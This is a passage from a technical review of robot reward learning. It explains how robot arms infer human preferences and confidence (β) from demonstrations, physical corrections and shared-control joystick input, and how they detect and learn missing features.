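The third scenario had the same instruction and the same missing feature, but the person's different starting position meant that the warning failed in some cases. Some of the paths that participants took to avoid their bodies now also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other participants took the shortest route around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the highlighted path from this group again gave low β for every hypothesis. The first group is an exception to the claim in Bobu's short summary of the work that poorly explained demonstrations always produced low β.

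Bobu and colleagues consider the results reasonable even here, because the robot either finds a known feature that accomplishes the task or reports low confidence. That assessment is too generous in the first case. "Avoid the laptop" protects the person only while she and the laptop stay where they are. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot may steer around it and carry the coffee over her lap, with no sign in β that anything is wrong.

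The pooled belief had low β because some people in the group took the other route. A robot in a one-person household wouldn't have had this check if its owner preferred the route that avoided both. It would have needed other evidence, such as demonstrations with the furniture rearranged.

Language can supply that evidence. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses nearly the same scene, with a mug, a table, a laptop and a person. The user gives a demonstration and a short instruction, which may be as vague as "stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the user wants the robot to avoid. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, and training penalises the learned reward for changing when the irrelevant ones change.

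In tests with vague instructions, the language model's suggestions included the right one 76% of the time. Each test preference concerned only one object, which is easier than a scene where a path avoids two things at once. "Stay away from me" would resolve the ambiguity in the third scenario, but only for a robot that records where the person is. Hwang and colleagues' robot includes the person's position among its 19 numbers.

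### Keeping the cup close to the table

In the last scenario, the robot knew the feature and people sincerely tried to show it, yet single demonstrations looked noisy because of how the designers had defined closeness to the table. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the best path drops to the table at once and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural.

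Suppose the cup starts 0.5 m above the table and the path has eleven evenly timed points. The cup's heights at those points add up to 0.5 m if it reaches the table by the second point and stays there, and to 2.75 m if it descends steadily. By the robot's measure, the ordinary way of lowering a cup is more than five times as bad as the best way.

Bobu and colleagues treat this as a case of a person having difficulty giving a good demonstration. They expect similar trouble with other unintuitive features, such as the total energy a system uses or features learned by a neural network. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) adds that people may underemphasise a feature because it is physically hard to demonstrate. But the fault in this case could equally lie in the feature, since most of the participants agreed on what "close to the table" looked like and the formula didn't match. On that view,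 the weak result from one demonstration was a valid warning, though it didn't show what needed fixing.

Pooling helped here because each demonstration slightly favoured the right weights, and the update multiplies these small advantages. If each one favours the right weights by only 1.5 to 1, twelve together favour them by about 130 to 1. But most participants departed from the ideal path in the same way, so their departures didn't cancel out as random slips would. More demonstrations lead the robot to whichever weights best fit this shared habit. In this study those were the right weights, but if a mixture of "close to the table" and "efficient" had fitted gradual lowering slightly better, pooling would have made the robot confident in the mixture.

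## Pushing a robot arm to correct it

Bobu and colleagues could analyse their demonstrations after the participants had finished, but when a person pushes the arm as it carries the cup, the robot has to work out what she meant soon enough to change the rest of the movement. A push also gives the robot less information than a demonstration of a whole path, because it is a brief force that the robot measures as seven torques, one for each joint.

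Many robots give way like a spring when pushed, for safety, but learn nothing from the push. When the person lets go, the robot returns to its planned path, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward.

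### Every push changes the weights

Their robot responds to a push in four steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The ends stay where they are and the bend spreads smoothly to the neighbouring points, which gives a complete path that the person might have wanted.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent path.
3. It moves the weights according to the difference.
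4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it until the next push.

With costs instead of rewards, the third step is

new θ = old θ − α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where α sets the size of the step. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the total for table distance falls, and the robot makes distance from the table more costly. Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule by looking for the weights that most favour the bent path over the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights.

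Ten people tested the method by teaching an arm to keep a cup upright, near the table or away from a laptop. The learning arm required significantly less force and time than an arm that only gave way like a spring, and its paths were closer to the desired ones. Participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find the learning arm any easier to predict.

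However, the arm had only two features in each task, its speed and the one participants had been asked to correct. It therefore always had the right feature available and had only one weight to get right.

### How levelling a cup changes the weight on height

Suppose instead that the robot measures the cup's distance from the table but not its angle, and that the weight on table distance starts at 0. The person sees the cup tilting and twists the gripper upright. In doing so she also drags the arm down a little, which lowers the total table distance by 0.1. With α at 2, the rule gives

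new θ = 0 − 2 × (−0.1) = 0.2

The robot now carries the cup lower but still tilted. She twists the gripper again, this time lifting it slightly, and the model's weight on table distance goes back down. Her corrections can't keep the cup level because the model has no weight for its angle. Bobu and colleagues show an example on a real arm, where the weight on table distance keeps changing and the path oscillates while the person tries to keep the cup upright.

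This is the unintended learning described earlier, and it can also happen when the robot has every feature it needs. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) note that someone who pushes a cup towards the table may tilt it by accident. They assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of time steps in which the person had to correct the robot from 5.24 to 3.56.

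The results with 12 real people were mixed. With the one-feature rule, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction than with the old rule, and it learned better weights when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height needed correcting, the robot ended up with a worse height but a better angle.

The one-feature rule doesn't help with a missing feature, because it always attributes the push to something the robot already measures. In the example above, table distance is the robot's only feature, so the rule would make the same mistake.

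### Effort as a clue

To notice that a push makes no sense, the robot needs an estimate of β. The joint update over θ and β is too slow here, since the weights can take any value and the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues found a way to estimate β without knowing θ, based on the assumption that people don't push harder than they have to. They add the effort of pushing to the person's cost:

cost = θ · Φ(bent path) + λ‖u‖²

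Here u is the list of torques, ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is the price of effort.

They then assume that the person first decides what feature values she wants and afterwards picks a push that produces them. All the pushes she could pick have the same effect on the features, so the term with θ is the same for all of them and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. Only effort remains:

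P(u | features, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖v‖²) dv

The integral runs over every push v with the same effect on the known features as u. Let u* be the smallest of these pushes. Bobu and colleagues approximate the integral by a bell curve centred on u*, a standard shortcut called the Laplace approximation. A higher β makes the bell curve narrower by a factor of √β in each of the k dimensions of the push, so that

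P(u | features, β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The best estimate of β is the value that makes the observed push most probable. Taking the logarithm gives (k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), plus a constant. Its slope is zero when k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The bracket is the person's surplus effort, beyond what the change in the known features required. If she pushed straight towards the table, there is little surplus and β̂ is high. If she pushed mostly sideways and the cup came down a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low. The rest of her effort must have been for something else, or for nothing in particular.

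For the seven-jointed arm k is 7, and λ can be set to 1. The first two rows below compare two equally strong pushes. The other two rows repeat them at a different strength, on the assumption that the features change in proportion to the push:

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | Surplus | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Levelling the cup | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.39 |
| Straight down, twice as hard | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.88 |
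| Levelling the cup, a third as hard | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 3.5 |

The first two rows come out as they should. The others show a weakness in β̂, which depends on the amount of surplus effort rather than its share of the total. A gentle twist to level the cup gets the same 3.5 as a firm push straight down, although 90% of the twist did nothing to lower the cup. The robot will therefore rate a person with a light touch as more rational than a forceful one. This does limited harm because a gentle push also changes the features less, so the robot learns less from it.

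The robot finds u* with a standard numerical solver. If a push has no surplus, β̂ is infinite, which a prior on β can prevent. Because people often change several features by accident, Bobu and colleagues calculate a separate β̂ for each known feature.

### Explained or not

The robot still has to decide whether 0.39 is low enough to ignore the push. Bobu and colleagues introduce a hidden variable, called "relevance" in the 2018 paper, that is 1 if the robot's features can explain what the person wanted to change and 0 if they can't. The robot can infer its value from β̂ after calibration.

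For the calibration, the researchers tell people what to correct, so they know which pushes the robot's features can explain. They calculate β̂ for every push and fit one curve to the values from explained pushes and another to the values from unexplained ones. The curves are chi-squared distributions, which have a long tail to the right, and each feature gets its own pair. During a task, the robot considers both cases equally likely at first and applies Bayes' rule:

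P(explained | β̂) = P(β̂ | explained) / (P(β̂ | explained) + P(β̂ | unexplained))

Suppose values near 3.5 are four times as common among explained pushes as among unexplained ones, and values near 0.39 are four times as common among unexplained pushes. The robot then gives the straight push an 80% chance of being explained and the levelling push a 20% chance. The choice of λ doesn't affect these figures, because doubling λ would halve every β̂, both in the calibration data and in use.

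The robot also considers how much the features changed. If the push is explained, the change should lower the person's cost. If it is unexplained, Bobu and colleagues treat the change as random noise around the feature values of the planned path. Writing ΔΦ for the change, the new rule is

new θ = old θ − α × w × ΔΦ

w = P(explained | β̂) × L₁ / (P(explained | β̂) × L₁ + P(unexplained | β̂) × L₀)

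With a single feature, L₁ is exp(−θΔΦ) and L₀ is √(ν/π) × exp(−νΔΦ²), where ν controls how narrow the noise is. Because L₁ uses the new θ, θ appears on both sides of the equation, and the robot has to solve for it numerically.

The factor w is the probability that the push was explained, given both β̂ and the change in features. If the robot is certain that it can explain the push, w is 1 and the rule is the same as the old one. If it is certain that it can't, w is 0 and the weights don't change. When w is between 0 and 1, the robot takes part of the step.

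How large a part depends heavily on ν, which the designer has to set. In the example, levelling the cup lowers the total table distance by 0.1. The straight push lowers it by 0.3, since u* is three times as strong. With α at 2 and the weight starting at 0, the robot takes these shares of the old rule's step:

| ν | Straight down (80% explained) | Levelling the cup (20% explained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 82% |
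| 50 | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With ν at 50, the method works well. The straight push has nearly its full effect, while levelling the cup raises the weight on table distance to 0.02 instead of 0.2. With ν at 0.01 or 1,000, the robot learns from the levelling push almost as if it had never calculated β̂. Bobu and colleagues note that the new rule becomes the old one when ν is very small or very large. They recommend using the calibration data to find a value in between, but had no automatic way to do so.

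### The calibration study

To collect labelled pushes, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to correct an arm that was carrying a cup along a fixed path. The arm did not learn from their pushes. The researchers asked each person to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, and to intervene only once per run.

They then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about different subsets of the features. The same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another, so they could reuse it to study the effect of a missing feature.

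β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Values for unexplained pushes were close to 0, while those for explained pushes had a higher mean and a wider range. The unexplained pushes nevertheless changed the known features by a noticeable amount, so a robot with the old rule would have learned from them.

But the two groups overlap, so the robot can't always tell which group a single push belongs to, even though the means differ significantly. Bobu and colleagues attribute the wide range of β̂ for explained pushes to differences in how well people made the correction. A clumsy attempt to lower the cup can produce a β̂ as low as an attempt to level it.

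The F statistic of 9.91, with 521 residual degrees of freedom, gives a rough idea of the overlap. The explained-or-not label accounts for about 2% of the variation in β̂ that the analysis didn't attribute to other factors. This may understate how well β̂ separates the groups, because a few very high values can dominate the variation. Still, it suggests that many single pushes will leave the robot unsure, which is a good reason to scale the update by a probability instead of applying a strict cutoff.

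### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then tested the complete method on 12 people, using two learning rules and two kinds of task. One arm used the old rule, which amounts to a fixed β, and the other used the new rule with β̂. In half of the tasks the robot knew about the feature that needed correcting, and in the other half it didn't:

| Task | What was wrong | Did the robot know the feature? |
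|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup too high above the table | Yes |
| 2 | Cup too high above the table | No |
| 3 | Cup at the wrong angle | Yes |
| 4 | Cup at the wrong angle | No |

Before each task, participants saw the robot's initial path and the path they were supposed to teach it. They had one practice round and two recorded rounds with each rule, in random order, and did not know how either rule worked. When the feature was missing, the researchers also asked them to correct any other unwanted changes in the robot's movement.

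The main measure was regret, defined here as the difference between the feature values of the ideal path and those of the path the arm took. The researchers also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, since a large total suggests that the robot kept revising its estimate of the person's goals.

| | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with β̂ (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
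| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with β̂ (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The new rule reduced the damage when a feature was missing and had no detectable disadvantage when the feature was known. The second result is weaker, because a study of 12 people can be too small to detect a modest disadvantage, and a high p-value doesn't establish that two methods are equally good. The test conditions also closely resembled the calibration, with the same cup, the same type of arm and two of the same features, so the study doesn't show whether the fitted curves would work for another robot or in another kitchen.

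In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule, for example less need to undo their corrections (p = 0.0046). The degrees of freedom given with this p-value would imply about 0.02 instead, but the difference is significant either way. Participants' ratings of how well the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly. This is roughly what one would expect, since the new rule reduces unintended learning but gives the robot no way to learn what the person actually wanted.

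### Clumsy people and known features

The calibration overlap suggests that the method will sometimes ignore people whose goal the robot can represent. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a robot that had all the relevant features, so any failure to explain a push was a false alarm. They point out that a robot that learns only from nearly optimal pushes may learn nothing from a very noisy person.

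StROL instead assumes that the person wants something the robot can represent, and tries to interpret even a noisy push correctly. Before the robot interacts with anyone, the designer supplies a list of likely preferences and a model of the mistakes people make. A neural network then learns a correction to the old update rule, so that as many simulated pushes as possible move the weights closer to the simulated person's true ones. The correction can't be larger than the old rule's step.

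Mehta and colleagues asked 12 people to teach an arm three ways of carrying a cup past a pitcher. StROL led to significantly lower regret and less correction time than either Bobu and colleagues' method or the rule that updates one feature at a time. With the two older methods, some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still had high regret, while others gave up after a few pushes.

This shows there are better ways to learn from clumsy people when nothing is missing, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by false alarms, because StROL also beat the one-feature rule, which never ignores a push. StROL also had an advantage in two of the three tasks, because the correct preferences were among those it had trained on. In a simulation with an arm, where the list of likely preferences was wrong, its regret did not differ significantly from that of the confidence-based method (p = 0.31).

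StROL would be a poor choice for the robot that can't measure the cup's angle. It isn't trained on pushes about missing features, so we have no reason to expect it to ignore them. If a person tries to level the cup, the robot might well become confident that she has a preference about height. The designer has to guess whether a clumsy user or an incomplete model is the more likely problem. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the robot could estimate how far the person is from optimal and rely more on StROL's correction when she is further away. But this would make the error worse if she looks irrational only because a feature is missing.

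### Pushes that make sense for the wrong reason

A known feature can happen to explain a push made for a different reason, as with the demonstrations that avoided both the person and the laptop. If the person pushes hot coffee straight down to keep it away from her face, and the robot's only feature is distance to the table, β̂ is high and the robot learns to carry the cup close to the table.

Such coincidences become more likely as the robot gains features, and Bobu and colleagues tested only a few, in one kind of task. They also acknowledge that a low β̂ can mean that the Boltzmann model is wrong about how people choose their pushes. Someone might push harder than necessary because she enjoys feeling in control, or because she isn't sure the robot has noticed.

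Combining pushes with spoken or written instructions could remove some of this ambiguity. *QuickLAP* (2025) does this, using a language model to interpret the instructions. In a task where the robot had to weigh avoiding an obstacle against reaching its goal, the average squared error in the weights was 0.102 when it learned from pushes alone and 0.044 when it also had the instructions. The error was 0.043 when the robot updated the weights from the instructions alone, though the language model's prompt still described the push. These results apply only to features the robot already has. If it has no feature for the cup's angle, an instruction to keep the cup level still has no weight to change.

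When the feature is missing and the robot correctly detects this, it keeps its old weights and continues with the cup tilted. The person must hold the cup level herself or accept the spill. Bobu and colleagues would like the robot to switch to a richer set of hypotheses instead, or to identify the feature and add it to its model. They doubt that one push would be enough, because it provides very little data compared with the number of features that could be missing.

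## Sharing control of a robot arm with its operator

A push lasts only a moment, but a person who steers an arm with a joystick gives the robot evidence about her goal throughout the task. People with disabilities use such arms, often mounted on a wheelchair, for everyday tasks. Steering one is slow work, because a joystick controls only a few directions at a time and the arm may have seven joints. In shared autonomy, the robot guesses what the operator intends and helps her do it. A common way to help is to blend her command with the robot's own:

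movement = s × her command + (1 − s) × the robot's command

Here s is her share of the control, between 0 and 1.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) give the robot a list of possible intents, each with its own cost function. For reaching a goal, the function adds up the arm's distance from the goal at every step. For a skill such as pouring, the function can be a neural network. The robot picks the most probable intent, plans the lowest-cost path for it, and uses the first movement on that path as its command.

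### Help with the wrong task

If the operator wants something that isn't on the robot's list of goals, the robot helps her do something else. To show this, Zurek and colleagues simulated an arm that knew two goals and moved it along the best path to a third goal that it didn't know. The robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to nearly 1, because its beliefs have to add up to 1 and that goal fit the path less badly than the other. The robot's confidence in both known goals stayed low.

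Some robots use their belief about the operator's intent to set her share of control. She has full control while all the intents are equally likely, and loses it as the belief in one of them approaches 1. On this path, such a robot would have left her with no control, although she was steering perfectly towards her goal.

Other robots reduce the operator's share of control as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal. Zurek and colleagues found this rule more robust, because the robot doesn't interfere while the arm is far from any known goal, and they used it as their standard blending method for comparison. But the rule doesn't account for the arm's earlier path, so the robot takes over whenever the operator passes near a known goal on the way to an unknown one.

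The same thing happens with real arms. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, asked 18 people to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. One version of the robot was programmed with only the two front objects as possible goals. It always assigned high confidence to one of them, because it calculated confidence from the operator's current command and the arm's distance to each object. People did significantly worse with this help than without any. On a seven-point scale, they rated their frustration at 5.28 with it and 1.61 without it, and none preferred it. They could complete the task only because the robot's share of control never exceeded 80%.

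### Confidence in each intent

Zurek and colleagues instead estimate a separate β for each intent. The estimate depends on how much the operator's movements so far have added to the cost of the whole task:

excess cost = cost of her path so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start

The excess is zero if she has followed the best path for that intent. Every detour adds to it.

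To find the probability of her path so far, the robot has to consider every complete path that begins the way hers did. In the Boltzmann model, this means dividing a sum over all the ways of finishing by a sum over all complete paths. Both sums are too large to compute, so Zurek and colleagues approximate each with a bell curve around the best path, as Bobu and colleagues did for pushes. If each step consists of k numbers, a complete path of T steps has Tk numbers and the unfinished part has (T − t)k. Each number contributes a factor of 1/√β to its sum. Most of these factors cancel in the division, and the numbers for the t steps already taken remain:

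P(path so far | intent, β) ≈ constant × β^(tk/2) × exp(−β × excess cost)

The value of β that makes her path most probable, found in the same way as for a push, is

β̂ = tk / (2 × excess cost)

This is the formula for a push, but with t steps' worth of numbers instead of one step's, and excess cost instead of surplus effort.

The t in the numerator makes β̂ depend on the average excess cost per step. Even a good operator makes small errors all the time, so her total excess cost keeps growing. Suppose k is 3 and she adds 0.5 to the cost at every step. After 10 steps the excess is 5 and β̂ is 30/10 = 3. After 40 steps the excess is 20 and β̂ is 120/40 = 3. Without the t, β̂ would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier value although she was steering just as well.

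Zurek and colleagues use a prior on β that adds a constant λ to the excess cost, which keeps β̂ finite for a perfect operator. The prior also makes the robot wait before it helps, because β̂ rises gradually even when the operator makes no errors. With λ at 15, such an operator has a β̂ of 30/30 = 1 after 10 steps and 120/30 = 4 after 40.

The same numbers can be used to explain why the robot in the simulation believed strongly in one goal while its confidence was low. Suppose that after 40 steps towards a goal the robot doesn't know, the excess cost is 105 for one known goal and 115 for the other. The values of β̂ are 120/240 = 0.50 and 120/260 = 0.46, so both goals explain the path poorly. But with β fixed at 1, the difference of 10 makes the first goal exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable as the second (if the constants are equal), so the robot is 99.995% sure of the first goal.

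### Who controls the arm

The operator's share depends on the β̂ of the most probable intent:

her share = min(1, 1/β̂)

If β̂ is 4, she has 25% of the control and the robot has 75%. If β̂ is 0.5, then 1/β̂ is 2, which the formula caps at 1, so she has full control. The robot contributes nothing until β̂ rises above 1.

The size of β̂ depends on the units of the cost function. The designer therefore has to scale each cost function, including those the robot learns, so that β̂ = 1 is a sensible point for the robot to start helping.

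### Adding a new intent

If β̂ is below a chosen threshold for every intent on the list, the robot concludes that the operator's intent is missing and asks her to demonstrate it. She then steers the arm through the task several times without assistance, so the recorded paths show what she wants without the robot's influence. The robot can't conclude that an intent is missing during the first few steps, because λ keeps every β̂ low then.

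The robot learns a cost function for the task, in the form of a neural network, from these demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. Training lowers the cost of the demonstrated paths and raises the cost of the paths the robot would currently choose, until the robot's choices resemble the demonstrations. The robot then adds the new intent to its list and calculates a β̂ for it as it does for the others. The computation grows in proportion to the number of intents, but a computer can plan for all of them in parallel.

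This goes further than the robot that ignored unexplained pushes, because the operator eventually gets help with what she wanted. But she has to teach each task as a whole, so a cost function for pouring doesn't help the robot with a different task in which the cup also has to stay level.

### Eleven people and a simulated arm

Because of the pandemic, Zurek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints, which eleven people, most with a technical background, steered with eight keys. In one task, they moved the arm to a goal that the robot knew. The other two tasks, reaching a new goal and pouring out a cup at a new place, had intents that the robot didn't know. Participants did each task with no assistance, with standard blending by distance and with confidence-based blending. They then gave five demonstrations of each unknown intent and repeated those tasks with the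 learned cost functions.

The researchers measured effort as the number of key presses, and error as the squared difference between the path a participant took and the one she was supposed to take. They also added up the squared speeds along the path, as a measure of how smoothly the arm moved. The main results for confidence-based blending were:

| Comparison | Effort | Error | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
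| Known goal, against no assistance | Lower (p < 0.0001) | Lower (p = 0.0013) | Not reported |
| Unknown tasks before learning, against standard blending | Lower (p = 0.0005) | Lower (p = 0.005) | No significant effect |
| Unknown tasks after learning, against no assistance | Lower (p < 0.0001) | Not reported | Better (p = 0.0054) |

With the known goal, confidence-based blending was about as good as standard blending. Zurek and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one method is worse than another by more than a stated margin. Passing this test is better evidence that the new method is not meaningfully worse than a high p-value alone would be.

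Before the robot learned the unknown tasks, it left people in control of them, and their results were close to those with no assistance. The evidence is weaker for pouring, where the test allowed the error to be up to 4.5 higher, compared with 1.4 for the unknown goal.

Standard blending moved the arm more smoothly than the other methods in the pouring task, but only because it forced people to a known goal and prevented them from pouring. This probably explains why the choice of method showed no effect on smoothness across the two unknown tasks. In the unknown-goal task alone, confidence-based blending was significantly smoother than standard blending (p = 0.0032).

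Learning helped more with pouring than with the simple movement to an unknown goal. For that movement, the learned cost function reduced the number of key presses but didn't reduce the error or make the movement smoother. A person can steer accurately to a point without help, so the robot had little to improve.

In the survey, people gave both kinds of blending good ratings for the known goal. For the unknown tasks, they gave poor ratings to every method except confidence-based blending after learning. The survey asked whether the robot understood the task and gave useful help, and a robot that only returns control does neither.

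### Noisy operators and similar tasks

Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator with a known intent might appear to be doing something new. With the same numbers as before, an operator whose excess cost after 40 steps is 15 has a β̂ of 2, and the robot does half the work. If her hand shakes and the excess is 60, β̂ is 0.8 and the robot gives her no help. This is a serious problem for an assistive arm, because the people who steer least precisely may need the most help. The robot might also ask such an operator to demonstrate a task that it already knows. A study of eleven people pressing keys in a simulator, most of them with technical experience, is unlikely to show how often this would happen.

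An independent test found the opposite error. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) had 10 people steer a real arm through kitchen tasks. When the robot knew only how to drop a lemon into a pan, the researchers asked people to pour soup into the pan. When it knew both of those tasks, they asked people to stir. The robot with confidence-based blending should have returned control each time, but its average share of control was close to the 60% maximum that the researchers allowed, and people took significantly longer than with no assistance.

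Part of the reason may be that the tasks were alike. Dropping a lemon and pouring soup both begin with picking something up and carrying it to the middle of the pan, so a known intent explains much of the unknown task. Jonnavittula and colleagues show mathematically why a new goal near a known one is the worst case for their own robot. Suppose the operator's goal is 10 cm from the robot's, and each steers towards its own goal at a speed proportional to the distance left. If the robot is sure of the wrong goal and has 60% of the control, the arm comes to rest 6 cm from the operator's goal, and with 75% it rests 7.5 cm away. If the goals are far apart, the operator's commands look unfamiliar and the robot returns control, while if they almost coincide, the error is too small to matter.

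The learned cost functions may also be at fault. Jonnavittula and colleagues implemented the method themselves for the comparison. If a learned cost function varies too little from one path to another, every path has a low excess cost and therefore a high β̂. The results don't distinguish this problem from a weakness in the method itself, but anyone who uses the method with learned intents faces the same risk.

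Their own robot, SARI, learns to imitate the operator's past commands instead of estimating β. A separate neural network learns to tell familiar behaviour from artificially distorted copies of it, and the less familiar the operator's behaviour looks, the more control she gets. In the kitchen study, SARI was significantly less confident on the unknown tasks. In a simulation with increasingly noisy commands, it kept helping with a drawer it had seen before and didn't resist when the operator reached for a new cup. This suggests that a robot can tolerate some noise without becoming overconfident, at least when it has examples of the person's own behaviour. But the simulated noise was random, and a real tremor or habitual steering error may not be.

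### Proposing new goals during the task

A robot can also look for the missing intent before it asks for a demonstration. Belsare and colleagues used a camera on the arm to find every object in view and treated each one as a possible goal. This solved the problem of the object behind the other two, but the robot still wouldn't recognize that someone wants to pour. *CASPER* (2025) uses a model trained on images and text to infer both a skill and an object from the operator's commands.

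In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new goals throughout the task. For example, if the robot has just opened the oven, putting food in it becomes a likely goal. The robot compares the direction of the operator's command with the direction it would move for each goal. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, the robot returns full control to the operator, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals.

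This test is much less strict than checking for a low β̂. An operator who steers 80 degrees away from a proposed goal still passes, and the robot could become sure of that goal if the others fit even worse. Fu and colleagues limit the effect of such mistakes by having the robot help only when its belief in one goal exceeds 80%. Even then, the robot contributes only 10% of the movement, so the operator can easily overrule it.

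In a study with 12 people and a real arm, participants finished tasks about as quickly and as often as they did without assistance, but spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred this method to the alternatives, which included CASPER. Some said CASPER kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal. Even when the robot proposed the right goal, people had to steer it through the whole task the first time if it had no skill for that task. The language model then used a recording of this to write a skill for the next attempt.

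## Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

Zurek and colleagues' robot learns each new task as a whole. If it learned the missing feature instead, it could reuse that feature in later tasks.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this, called FERL. The person teaches the feature with feature traces, short movements from states where the feature is strongly present to states where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she holds the robot's arm over the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

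### From an unexplained push to a new feature

The method starts with a push on the moving arm:

1. The robot estimates β̂ from the push, as in the earlier work on corrections.
2. If β̂ is above a threshold, the robot updates the weights of its known features as usual. If β̂ is below the threshold, it stops and asks for feature traces, typically ten.
3. It trains a small neural network on the traces. The network takes the raw state, such as the positions of the joints and nearby objects, and returns the value of the new feature.
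4. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

The last step is necessary because the traces teach the robot how to measure the feature but not how much it matters to the person. Take the earlier example of the person who levels a cup and accidentally drags it down, lowering the total table distance by 0.1. Suppose she has now taught the robot to measure tilt, and that her push lowered the total tilt by 2. With α at 2, the usual rule gives

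new weight on tilt = 0 − 2 × (−2) = 4

The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the weight on table distance stays at 0. The push that previously taught the robot to carry the cup lower now teaches it to keep the cup level.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) extended the method and described its implementation in more detail in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. The robot records the arm's displacement by the push 100 times a second and calculates β̂ from the first reading. The researchers used a threshold of 0.1, which they did not tune extensively. Giving traces moves the arm away from its path, so the researchers return it to where it stopped before it resumes the task.

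### Training on ordered pairs

People are unreliable at putting exact numbers on a feature, so the network learns from comparisons. Within a trace, each state should have at least as much of the feature as any later state. A trace of 40 states therefore gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 ordered pairs.

Order within each trace is not enough. One trace could run from 1 down to 0.6 and another from 0.4 down to 0, both in perfect order, although the person began both directly over the laptop. The method therefore also pairs the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other, and treats these pairs as ties. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, so the total for ten traces of 40 states is

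10 × 780 + 2 × 45 = 7,890 training pairs

The network is trained with the Boltzmann formula for two options, using the feature value φ in place of the reward:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the logistic function of the difference φ(s) − φ(s′). The loss for an ordered pair is −ln P(s ranks above s′). For a tie, it is the average of the losses for the two possible orders. The feature runs from 0 to 1, so the difference is at most 1 in either direction:

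| φ(s) − φ(s′) | Loss if s should rank higher | Loss if the two should tie |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. Ordered pairs push the two values apart in the right direction, and ties pull them together. A few pairs in the wrong order, such as those recorded when the person's hand briefly drifts back towards the laptop, do little harm because the rest outweigh them.

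Only about 1% of the pairs are ties, so the network may learn different values for the starts of different traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore include each tie five times and multiply its loss by ten, which raises the ties' share of the total weight to over a third.

Some features also need traces that cover only part of the range. The person can say, for example, that a trace starts at 30% of the maximum. The robot then adds the missing 70% of the range to that trace's starting value before comparing it with the others, so the starting values can still be treated as equal.

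The figure of 7,890 overstates how much the person has told the robot. The 39 pairs of neighbours determine the order of 40 states, so the other 741 pairs add nothing. The pairs also don't show how quickly the feature falls. One person might want a strict 30 cm exclusion zone around the laptop, while another might gradually worry less over the same 30 cm, and both could give the same traces. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that discontinuous features such as constraints may be cumbersome to teach this way.

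### Why a trace says more about a feature than a demonstration

An alternative is deep inverse reinforcement learning (deep IRL), which uses demonstrations to train a neural network that computes the whole reward from the raw state. It needs no list of features, but many different rewards can explain the same few demonstrations, and the network may learn one that fails as soon as the robot leaves the demonstrated paths.

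A missing feature is hard to teach by demonstration partly because a good demonstration avoids the states the person dislikes. Someone who shows the robot how to carry a cup around a laptop never holds the cup over the laptop, so the robot gets no direct example of what she is trying to prevent. A feature trace starts in one of those disliked states, such as with the cup over the laptop.

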